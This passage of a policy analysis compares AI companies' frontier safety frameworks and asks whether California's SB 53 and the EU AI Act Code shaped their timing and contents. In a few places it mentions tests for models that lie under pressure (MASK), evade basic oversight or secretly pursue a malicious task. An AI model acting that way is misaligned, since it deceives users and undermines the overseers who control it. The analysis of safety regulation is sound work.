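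The date in May doesn't match any deadline. The nearest was 2 August, when EU enforcement began, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention it. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presented both frameworks as part of the company's preparation for the next phase of the EU AI Act. OpenAI had not revised the Preparedness Framework since 2025.

### xAI writes for California, then for the EU

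xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, soon after it agreed to sign the Code's safety chapter. The date suits an EU explanation, but the contents fit it less well. The text has two main subjects, malicious use and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute, while the Code has four compulsory risks. xAI did give figures for the deaths and economic damage that would make malicious use catastrophic.

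Its next version was much more clearly written for SB 53. On 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and declared that it complied with the law. The first footnote quotes SB 53's full definition of catastrophic risk. xAI also attached a disclosure about its training data under another Californian law, AB 2013, which suggests that it was preparing its paperwork for the two laws together.

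xAI seems to have adapted an older text in some haste. In the description of one biology test, a footnote and page number from another version interrupt a sentence about how researchers built the test. The two main subjects from August also remain.

The December framework is unusual because it sets two numerical limits for releasing a model. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The other limit used MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie, and a model had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases.

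The limit on honesty was very loose, since a model that lied under pressure 49 times out of 100 would have passed. The limit on restricted questions was stricter, but it depended on a test that xAI kept internal. xAI also left itself some room to depart from test results by writing that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. Even so, the limits specified exactly what result would count as a failure, which few frameworks do.

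The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer includes either limit. xAI (2026) took the framework's main terms and its four risks from the EU Code and did not mention SB 53.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law or code cited for the framework | SB 53 | EU Code |
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
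| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 | No numerical limit |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No numerical limit |
| Tests named | Several, including MASK and the Virology Capabilities Test | None |
| When xAI may proceed | Limits above, with room to weigh benefits against risks | Only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable |
| Security against theft | Aims to stop a motivated non-state actor | Must set a goal that also considers state-sponsored actors |

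In some ways the June version is stronger. xAI now promises to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin of safety, and it no longer says that benefits might outweigh a bad test result. It also plans to defend against more capable thieves. But xAI removed the numbers that had defined "acceptable". It also removed the detailed list of steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that its models must not help with, and the names of the outside organisations that helped draw it up.

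xAI gives no reason in the document for removing the limits. If the change was material, SB 53 requires a published justification, though xAI could put one somewhere else. The framework probably still serves as its document for California, because it keeps the December title, "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", and need not name the law.

In xAI's rewrite, two sentences on how the company weighs the risk that remains after safeguards are identical to sentences in OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier. xAI may have copied OpenAI, or both may have used a common template. In one of the sentences, both companies say that they review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI lists its tiers on the following pages, but xAI lists none. The Code requires xAI to define its tiers in the version of the framework it gives the AI Office.

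### Keeping two documents or one

Anthropic and OpenAI give almost the same reason for keeping two documents. They use the compliance framework to meet legal requirements and the voluntary policy to express their own views about the most serious risks, including where those go beyond the law. This lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine if it falls short. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, for example, include unprecedented levels of information security. If the company had promised these in its SB 53 framework, its lawyers would have had good reason to make them easier.

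The drawback is that the law may then bind a company only to its more guarded promises. Anthropic's commitment to pause was in the voluntary policy, so the company could remove it without following the statute's rule on changes. In that case the separation probably made little difference, because Anthropic published the change and its reasons at once, which is all SB 53 would have required.

Having two documents can also blur the line between binding and voluntary commitments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company decides to release a model. It is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix part of the framework OpenAI must follow in California. Anthropic (2026) mixes the two on its Transparency Hub, where it describes the Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy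 in an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul.

xAI avoids this confusion by using a single document, but it has no other document in which to keep promises that a new regulator doesn't require. Outsiders can also lose track of which version applies. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its 2026 Index up to 3 June, but still assessed xAI on the August 2025 text rather than the framework the company had written for California in December.

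## What Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Mistral published

Microsoft is the only one of these six companies known to have cited the new laws as the reason it revised its framework. Google DeepMind and Meta also issued new versions but did not attribute the changes to any law, though parts of both texts closely follow the EU Code or SB 53. Amazon and Nvidia do not appear to have revised the frameworks they published around the Paris summit. Mistral AI still seems to have no public framework.

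### Microsoft names three laws

Microsoft reissued its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2026. In the change log, Microsoft describes the new version as a "one year update" that follows the completion of the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but New York's legislators were still amending the RAISE Act that month.

According to the log, Microsoft made two changes because of regulation. It aligned the framework's scope with the laws, and it changed how often it updates the document. Microsoft now runs a first round of tests on any model covered by the frontier rules of the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. These tests measure general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, on benchmarks hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. If a model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it in more depth and rates it low, medium, high or critical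 for each dangerous capability. Microsoft still decides what counts as too dangerous, and it releases a model only if its rating is low or medium once safeguards are in place.

Several intervals in Microsoft's framework also match the legal ones. Microsoft repeats the first round of tests at least every six months, which is how often signatories of the Code must update the reports on their most capable models. It reviews its framework at least every 12 months and publishes material revisions within 30 days, as SB 53 requires.

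Microsoft also tests models it has substantially fine-tuned, including other companies' models. It counts fine-tuning as substantial if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If another company has not disclosed that figure, Microsoft sets the cutoff at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's.

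The first version of Microsoft's framework tracked three dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy. The second adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it covers all four risks that the Code makes compulsory. But Microsoft sets no thresholds for either addition and says it is still researching how to test for them. Without thresholds, it cannot rate a model low or critical for these risks, so it cannot apply its release rule to them. Because the Code requires tiers for both and Microsoft signed the whole Code, any framework it has given the AI Office should contain more than the public one.

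Microsoft doesn't say whether SB 53 covers any of its models, and its wording is consistent with either having such a model or only expecting to have one. If the law covered Microsoft on 1 January, the 2025 version had to serve as its frontier AI framework for at least a month, because the new version links to a Microsoft blog post dated 3 February.

Microsoft may well have published the second version of its framework in February 2026 because a yearly review was due. But a yearly review cannot explain the contents, which Microsoft traces to the three laws. The introduction still gives the Seoul commitments as the framework's origin.

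### Google DeepMind borrows the EU's vocabulary

Google DeepMind has revised its framework twice since the EU duties began. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) appeared on 22 September 2025, 51 days after those duties began and a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes version 3.0 to Google's work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions, and changes in best practice. It does not mention a law. The main addition was a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are good enough at AI research to speed up the field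 dangerously, and promised to decide explicitly whether a model's risks are acceptable.

Each of these changes has a legal counterpart. Manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and the Code lets a signatory proceed with a model only after finding its systemic risks acceptable. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage the risks from internal use. It is doubtful that SB 53 influenced Google, because the legislature had passed the bill only nine days earlier and Newsom could still have vetoed it. The Code is a more plausible influence, because Google had signed it that summer. Flynn and colleagues instead say that the manipulation threshold puts Google's own research on manipulative AI into practice. Both explanations could be true, since a company that already researches a risk will find it easier to write a threshold when a regulator asks for one.

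The evidence of EU influence is stronger in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its new glossary defines frontier models as ones that "display significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks", which is almost the same wording the AI Act uses to define a general-purpose AI model. The definition also includes "high-impact capabilities", the Act's test for systemic risk.

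Google's rule on reviewing its framework also closely matches the Code's. Google will review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if there is good reason to think that it has become seriously inadequate or that the company is not following it. The Code sets the same interval and trigger, and its reviews also cover both the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. Google also raised the level of security it recommends for models that pass its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The Code requires a company's security to address at least insiders and non-state attackers.

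Google's stated reason for version 3.1 was narrower: to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". It added Tracked Capability Levels below its existing thresholds to cover harm that is "significant but not severe". There are two so far. A model reaches one if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to create a material risk of significant harm. It reaches the other if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control.

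These lower levels may also have solved a legal problem. If a model helped a small group kill 60 people in a chemical attack, SB 53 would treat this as a catastrophe, since the law's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries. Google gives no figures for "severe" harm, so it was unclear whether version 3.0 covered such an attack. Version 3.1 should cover it under one level or the other. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left a similar gap. But Google does not say it added the lower levels to close this gap, and it added none for cyberattacks, where the same gap exists.

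With the new levels, Google's public framework has at least one threshold for each of the Code's four compulsory risks. Microsoft's lacks thresholds for two of them and OpenAI's for one. Google's thresholds are not easy to measure, though. The company calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and gives no test result that would show a model had reached it.

Google also describes in more detail how it decides that a risk is acceptable. A model that reaches no threshold passes automatically. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It also considers what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. Some of Anthropic's commitments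 now also depend partly on its competitors.

Google does not appear to have published a separate document for California or the EU. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, which lists every version, still gave 3.1 as the latest. SB 53 probably covers Google, and if so, the Frontier Safety Framework is presumably the document that California can enforce. But Google names no law in it, does not define catastrophic risk and sets out none of California's reporting deadlines. The only reference to SB 53 is a footnote linking to Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework, which Google lists among its influences.

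One addition in version 3.1 fills a gap under SB 53, which requires a framework to describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. No earlier version had a section on governance. The new section, published 106 days after the law took effect, is a single paragraph that names no committee or executive. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the new version an improvement overall but called this section thin.

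### Meta adopts much of SB 53 without naming it

The Future of Life Institute lists version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework as last updated on 14 July 2025, but that date probably marks a new upload or a small correction rather than a revision in response to the EU Code, which the Commission had published four days earlier. Meta (2025) describes version 1.1 as the "first iteration" of the framework, the AGORA database dates the text to 3 February 2025, and Meta's change log has no entry for July. In its announcement that February, Meta (2025) attributed the framework to its Seoul commitment.

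Meta made the first real revision on 7 April 2026, when it replaced its old framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new document adds loss of control to the existing risks of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons. It also names the executives responsible, commits Meta to a safety report with each major release, and changes the test for when a model is too dangerous.

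Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Meta would then stop developing it until it had found adequate safeguards. The new test is mainly whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. This is stricter, since a model can contribute substantially to an attack that was already possible without it. But the prescribed responses are more permissive. The response at the critical level has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change at the high level is smaller than it looks, because under the old framework Meta was already supposed to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate, the level at which it could release it.

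In a post the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta said it revised the framework because more capable models need stronger protections. The post introduced the framework together with a safety report on Muse Spark, Meta's new model. Meta doesn't name any law in the post or the change log, but many of the new provisions have close legal counterparts, as the table shows.

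| Provision in Meta's April 2026 framework | Closest legal counterpart |
|---|---|
| Covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | SB 53's definition of a frontier model |
| Publishes a justification when it changes the framework | SB 53's rule on material changes |
| Gives authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, "as appropriate" | SB 53's summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
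| Lets staff report dangers anonymously and sends them regular updates | SB 53's whistleblower rules |
| Explains redactions as far as it safely can | SB 53's rule on redactions |
| Reviews the framework early if it has reasonable grounds to think it inadequate or not followed | The EU Code's rule on reviews |
| Considers its plans for the next 12 months in each review | The EU Code's rule on reviews |

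The similarities in the first five rows can hardly all be coincidence. Meta's earlier definition of frontier AI had no FLOP figure, and the new one adopts California's number and most of its counting method. Meta also uses some of the statute's wording, as in its promise of a way to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".

The last two rows are more surprising, because Meta refused to sign the Code, yet its review rule follows the Code's almost step by step, down to having named executives "confirm" the updated text. Meta may have done this because methods that resemble the Code's are easier to defend to the Commission, or it may simply have borrowed a sensible rule.

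Meta's framework does not use the Code's list of risks and has no category for harmful manipulation, which the Code requires and SB 53 leaves out. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have signed at least the Code's safety chapter, and each has added manipulation to a public framework since the Code appeared. This difference is among the clearest signs that the EU and California have shaped different parts of these documents.

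Meta also treats radiological and nuclear weapons as a subject for further research. It argues that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a model's expert advice would not remove. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but SB 53 covers both types of weapon without making that distinction.

Meta's framework includes some unusually concrete tests. One applies to models that can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can secretly carry out a malicious task alongside the user's own. One example Meta gives of a criterion for accepting the risk is a score of at least 40% on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure that xAI also used. If the score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, a model could lie in 60% of cases and still pass. Another test is for a sharp acceleration in AI progress. Meta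 would consider this shown if models mastered new benchmarks in several fields within six months of their release, at least twice in each field within 18 months.

The launch of Muse Spark explains the date of the revision better than any legal deadline does, since SB 53 had already been in force for 96 days and EU enforcement was almost four months away. But the launch and the law are hard to separate, because SB 53 requires a transparency report at release that covers how the developer followed its framework. A company that had just trained its first model above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have a legal reason to have its framework ready by launch.

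Meta has not disclosed how much computing power Muse Spark took, and does not state in the announcement or the change log that SB 53 covers the company. If SB 53 does cover Meta, the revision might not comply, because the law requires a justification for each material change. Meta promises to record these justifications in the change log, but there it only describes the changes, including the removal of "Stop", without giving reasons. The only reason Meta gives is a general one in the announcement.

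### Amazon and Nvidia keep their Paris frameworks

Amazon was still using its original Frontier Model Safety Framework a year after the Paris summit. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested one of the company's most capable reasoning models in January 2026. Their paper, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, identifies the framework as the one Amazon published for the summit and mentions no newer version. Amazon does not appear to have issued one since. The company calls the framework a "living document" that it will update as models and testing methods improve.

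Amazon signed the whole Code, which requires risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to METR, Amazon's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but has no category for either of those risks. If Amazon has placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market since August 2025, it must have given the AI Office a fuller document than the one it published. The other possibility is that none of its newer models has reached 10^25 FLOP.

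The position in California is simpler, because SB 53 does not allow a company to keep its framework private. If the law covers Amazon, the company's February 2025 text, written seven months before the legislature passed the bill, has to meet all ten of the law's requirements. If Amazon is below the threshold, it did not need to revise the text. Amazon has made no known statement about whether the law covers it, and the lack of a new document is weak evidence that it considers itself outside the law.

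Even less is known about Nvidia. In its December 2025 edition, METR still lists the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that Nvidia published just after the Paris summit, with no new version number. But METR now credits Nvidia with conditions for halting development, which it had not found in March. METR may have read the same text differently, or Nvidia may have changed the text without renaming it.

Nvidia's document fits neither legal regime well. METR notes that it focuses more on the risks of particular uses than on catastrophe. Its categories are cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Under it, a model's risk depends on its abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. METR found no capability thresholds in the document, though both SB 53 and the Code expect a framework to address them.

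Nvidia may not need to comply with these laws yet. It has not signed the Code, and its largest model with a published estimate of training compute, Nemotron-4 340B, is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. If that model is on the EU market, the AI Act gives Nvidia until August 2027 to meet its duties for it, because Nvidia released it in 2024. A larger or more recent model could require Nvidia to comply sooner.

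### Mistral has promised a framework twice

Mistral AI made the Seoul commitments in 2024 and signed the EU Code in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from the company by 3 June 2026, and Mistral does not appear to have published one since.

Mistral failed to meet its Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. It still had not published one when its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke on a panel there on 10 February 2025. Anything it may have sent a regulator later would not change that, because the pledge was to publish.

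Under the EU Code, by contrast, a signatory can comply without publishing its framework. Davies (2025), in *Mistral, Europe’s AI champion, releases new, smaller frontier models*, reported the launch of Mistral Large 3 at the start of December 2025. The EU duties had applied for four months by then, so Mistral could not rely on the extra time that the EU AI Act allows for older models. Its obligations to the AI Office depend on whether the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

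The Code's safety chapter may require nothing of Mistral, because the company could have trained the model with less than 10^25 FLOP or persuaded the Commission that the model was an exception. The word "frontier" has no fixed meaning outside the statutes, so its use in coverage of the launch does not show whether the chapter applies.

If the model is in the class, Mistral may have written a framework and given it only to the AI Office. Assuming a release on 2 December, the Code would have required Mistral to confirm the framework by 18 November and hand it over within five business days, by 25 November. Mistral could then have relied on the Code's exceptions to publication, in which case outsiders could not tell whether it had fully complied or had no framework.

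The least favourable possibility is that Mistral needed a framework and did not write one. The Commission could not have fined Mistral before August 2026, so it would have had little to fear at first. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, which makes neglect more believable but does not prove it. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, which was an easy chance to explain itself. The only other companies that did not answer were xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

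Public information so far does not show which of these possibilities is correct, but the Commission's list of models with systemic risk would narrow them. If Mistral Large 3 is not on the list, the company probably does not have to give the EU a framework for it. If it is, either Mistral has given the AI Office a framework that is not public or it has broken its commitment under the Code. SB 53 would require Mistral to publish a framework only if it passed both the computing and the revenue thresholds, which seems unlikely for a company of its size.

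The table sets out what each of the six companies has published, with the reason it gave and the main alternative.

| Document | Date | Law named | Reason given | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | None in the announcement | Expert advice, experience and best practice | EU duties had begun 51 days earlier |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | None, apart from a link to Anthropic's SB 53 page | To spot less extreme risks sooner | EU Code, and possibly SB 53 |
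| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 3 February 2025; the July 2025 date is doubtful | None known | Seoul commitments | None needed |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | 7 April 2026 | None in the change log or announcement | More capable models need stronger protections | SB 53 and the launch of Muse Spark |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, revised | February 2026 | EU Code, SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yearly update after the new rules | First anniversary of the framework |
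| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025; no known revision | None known | Paris summit | None needed |
| Nvidia, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 17 February 2025; no new version listed by December 2025 | None known | Unclear | Seoul commitments |
| Mistral AI, no public framework | None | None | None | No model in the EU's systemic-risk class, a private submission, or neglect |

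## Did legal deadlines change timing more than summit pledges did?

The Seoul pledge led far more companies to publish a first framework than any law has so far. Legal deadlines have had more effect on companies that already had a framework. They best explain the dates of three documents published since August 2025, one from Anthropic and two from xAI, and partly explain the dates of three more.

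### How much notice companies had

| Deadline | Start of the notice period | Days of notice | Known frameworks from the last 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | Seoul pledge, 21 May 2024 | 265 | Meta (7 days before), Google DeepMind's revision (6), G42 (4), Amazon (1), and possibly Microsoft and Cohere |
| EU duties begin, 2 August 2025 | Publication of the Code, 10 July 2025 | 23 | None, leaving aside a doubtful date for Meta |
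| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | Governor's signature, 29 September 2025 | 94 | Anthropic (13), xAI (2) |
| EU enforcement begins, 2 August 2026 | Publication of the Code, 10 July 2025 | 388 | xAI (33), Anthropic's voluntary policy (25) |

The SB 53 dates come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the EU dates come from MLex's *AI model providers see final draft of EU AI Act's code* (2025) and artificialintelligenceact.eu.

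Companies could anticipate both laws before the short legal notice periods began. The AI Act received its final approval on the day of the Seoul announcement, 438 days before its duties for general-purpose models began. A copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three earlier drafts of the Code, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. SB 53's final amendments were public almost a month before Newsom signed it.

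Companies published close to the deadline under both the summit pledges and the law. Meta published its first framework when 97% of the time between Seoul and Paris had passed, and Amazon did so on the last day before the Paris summit. Under SB 53, Anthropic took 81 of the 94 days and xAI took 92. xAI may have taken a day longer, since its framework is dated 30 December but the file name is dated 31 December. These dates don't show that a law makes companies work faster than a pledge, because Anthropic and xAI were adapting documents they already had, while most of the companies that published for Paris were writing their first.

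Unlike the other dates, the start of the EU duties was not preceded by a known framework publication in the weeks before it. The Commission could not punish anyone for another year, and signatories of the Code could comply without publishing. Neither was true in California, so either could explain the difference.

### Few or no new publishers

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December 2025, although the EU duties had begun and California had passed SB 53 in between. Three of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there can account for at most nine first frameworks. Seven of those nine appeared in February 2025, most likely because of the Paris deadline.

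There is no sign that any company published its first framework in 2026. The Future of Life Institute examined nine companies for its July 2026 Index and found no published framework from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. An earlier comparison by the institute appeared to credit Z.ai with a framework, but the Index explicitly states that it has none. The other five companies had all published theirs before any of the laws applied. The Index covers only nine companies, however, so a lesser-known developer could have published a first framework unnoticed.

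xAI comes closest to being an exception. In March 2025, METR still labelled its framework a draft, and xAI issued the final version on 20 August, 18 days after the EU duties began. Anyone who refuses to count drafts could call xAI the first company that the law brought in. But xAI had owed a finished framework since the Paris summit, so it had a reason to publish one that summer with or without the EU.

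This comparison is somewhat unfair to the laws. SB 53 applies only to very large developers, and the four that it certainly or probably covered on its first day had all published frameworks already, so there were almost no first frameworks left for it to prompt. The EU's rules cover more models. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, and around fifteen more between that and the EU's threshold of 10^25. But if a company, perhaps Mistral, has given its first framework only to the AI Office, outsiders cannot count it.

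The pledge also had an advantage because its signatories had volunteered, and some would probably have published a framework eventually without a deadline. Their record is therefore little evidence of how pledges work in general. Even with this advantage, eight of the twenty signatories were still missing from METR's list in December 2025.

### A test for revisions

Attributing a revision to a law is harder, because companies also revise their frameworks for other reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in spring 2025, before either set of rules was final. A document is more likely to owe its date to a law if it meets these conditions:

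- the company names the law in the document or its announcement;
- the company gives the law as a reason for publishing;
- the contents follow the law's list of requirements;
- the document appeared in the 60 days before a legal deadline;
- nothing else, such as a model launch or a yearly review, explains the date equally well.

The evidence is strong if a document meets both date conditions and at least two of the other three. It is partial if the company connects the document with a law but the date does not fit or has another good explanation. Otherwise it is weak. The grades cover only timing, because a company can borrow a law's wording at any time.

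| Document | Names a law | Gives it as a reason | Contents follow a law | Within 60 days before a deadline | No equally good explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 20 August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | No, 18 days after | No, overdue draft | Weak |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 September 2025 | No | No | Partly | No, 51 days after | No, regular revision | Weak |
| Anthropic, compliance framework, 19 December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 13 days | Yes | Strong |
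| xAI, 30 December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, 2 days | Yes | Strong |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No, yearly review | Partial |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | Only to set it aside | No | No | Only version 3.4 | No, more capable models | Weak |
| Anthropic, compliance framework, March 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No, about five months | Unclear | Partial |
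| Meta, 7 April 2026 | No | No | Mostly | No, 96 days after SB 53 | No, launch of Muse Spark | Weak |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No | No | Partly | No, 107 days | No, regular revision | Weak |
| OpenAI, 28 May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, 66 days | No, federal campaign | Partial |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes, 33 days | Yes, on balance | Strong |

The table covers fifteen documents, counting each version of Anthropic's voluntary policy separately. The evidence is strong for three, partial for three and weak for nine.

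Anthropic's December framework is the clearest case and meets every condition. xAI's framework from the same month is nearly as clear. xAI replaced the title "Risk Management Framework" with the statute's term, "frontier AI framework".

xAI's June document is the least secure of the three strong cases. xAI cites the EU Code but does not give it as the reason for the rewrite. Its four frameworks have also come out at intervals of 181, 132 and 182 days, so it may simply revise the text about twice a year. But habit explains only the date. It does not explain why xAI replaced SB 53 with the EU Code as its model just before the Commission gained the power to fine it.

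Google has also released new versions at fairly regular intervals, and this is stronger evidence in its case that legal deadlines didn't set the timing, because neither of its recent versions came shortly before one. The version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page shows successive versions 263, 230 and 207 days apart. At that pace, a new version was due in the spring of 2026 regardless of what California or the EU did.

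Microsoft's revision is only partial evidence that legal deadlines changed timing, because the framework's first anniversary explains the date equally well. Some of the revision's contents also have a source other than the laws, since Microsoft says it changed how often it repeats its deeper tests to match "emerging industry standards".

### Why OpenAI published in May

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the hardest document to grade. OpenAI wrote it to meet SB 53 and the EU Code, so it would almost certainly not exist without them. But it came 147 days after SB 53 took effect and 66 days before EU enforcement, which is too late for it to be a response to the SB 53 deadline.

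OpenAI was also about to start a campaign in Washington. In early June it published a proposal for a national law, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which builds on what it calls an "emerging consensus" in state safety laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the proposal would write laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into a federal framework. OpenAI released it a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders. Promoting a national version of SB 53 would have been awkward for OpenAI without a framework written for SB 53 itself. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because OpenAI did not mention the proposal when it announced the framework.

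The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex may also have contributed. It left OpenAI relying on a framework whose wording the company had called ambiguous, which gave it good reason to write a separate document for regulators. If the dispute did contribute, the law affected OpenAI's timing through the prospect of a penalty rather than through a deadline.

The grades depend only slightly on the choice of 60 days. A limit of 70 days would include OpenAI's document, but the evidence would still be only partial because of the federal campaign. A limit of 30 days would reduce xAI's June document from strong to partial and leave the other grades unchanged.

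### What the dates alone can show

Without the companies' own statements, the publication dates would be poor evidence that the laws had any effect. The 60-day periods before SB 53 and EU enforcement cover 120 of the 365 days from 2 August 2025, or about a third. If companies had ignored the laws and published on random days, about five of the fifteen documents would have fallen within those periods. Four did, including a minor revision of Anthropic's voluntary policy unrelated to any legal deadline.

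Companies issued six of the fifteen documents in April and May 2026, the busiest months, although three were small revisions to Anthropic's policy. No legal deadline fell from April through June. Meta released Muse Spark in April, and Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. New models therefore explain the cluster at least as well as the laws do.

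Six companies are also too few for firm conclusions. They produced all fifteen documents, Anthropic produced seven of those, and the three strong cases come from two companies. If xAI had some private reason for its dates, only one strong case would remain.

Because the laws overlap, it is difficult to tell which one prompted a change. Anthropic's March 2026 revision of its compliance framework could have been a correction for California, preparation for EU enforcement, or both. The addition of harmful manipulation suggests EU influence, but few documents contain such a clue.

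The test also relies on companies to explain their reasons honestly and fully. A company may prefer to present a legal obligation as its own initiative, and SB 53 does not require it to name the law. The deadlines may therefore have influenced Google DeepMind's and Meta's timing more than their grades suggest. This is more likely for Meta, because its April framework follows SB 53 so closely.

### Errors in the trackers

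Organisations that track frameworks have overlooked documents that companies wrote for the new laws, and these mistakes affect the answer. The Future of Life Institute assessed xAI on the company's August 2025 framework, so it reported that xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, when xAI had already adopted SB 53's figure of 50. The institute also left out OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

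The institute nevertheless gives the laws more credit than the evidence supports. It links new and updated frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching American and EU deadlines. That is right for Anthropic and xAI and partly right for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind and Meta, there is little evidence beyond similar contents, and both published in April, more than three months after SB 53 took effect.

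CSIS says that SB 53 starts to apply in January 2027, but the correct date is January 2026. A reader relying on the CSIS date would think that Anthropic and xAI had published their frameworks a year early, apparently by choice. CSIS also counts only xAI and OpenAI as covered by the law, although Anthropic had treated itself as covered since December 2025.

METR's count of twelve has a different limitation. It counts companies, so it would not rise when a company that already has a voluntary policy adds a compliance framework, which is the main thing SB 53 led Anthropic to do. METR also checks each company's framework for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. The total rose from 84 out of a possible 108 in March 2025 to 89 in December. This is weak evidence that the new rules had an effect, because four of the six gains went to Cohere, Meta and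 Nvidia, none of which appears to have rewritten its framework between the two checks. METR probably read some of the same passages differently the second time.

### The case that the law changed timing

Anthropic provides the best evidence that the law affected timing, because its two documents cover the same models and many of the same concerns but had different timetables. The company revised its voluntary policy as its models improved, and only its compliance framework followed the law.

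OpenAI followed a similar pattern, leaving its Preparedness Framework unchanged after April 2025 but writing a new document to meet legal requirements. In both companies, the law's main effect was to create a new kind of document. Counting first-time publishers or revisions to voluntary policies would miss this effect.

The laws also have a lasting advantage over the pledge, which set a single date for publication. After the Paris summit, companies had no further deadline to meet, and CSIS notes that the summits moved away from safety towards investment and adoption. SB 53 keeps setting new deadlines because it requires yearly reviews and the publication of changes. A pledge could have included the same schedule, but nobody could have enforced it. Brookings describes the result of SB 53 as a move from a patchwork of self-regulation to concrete duties with penalties.

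### The case that the law codified existing practice

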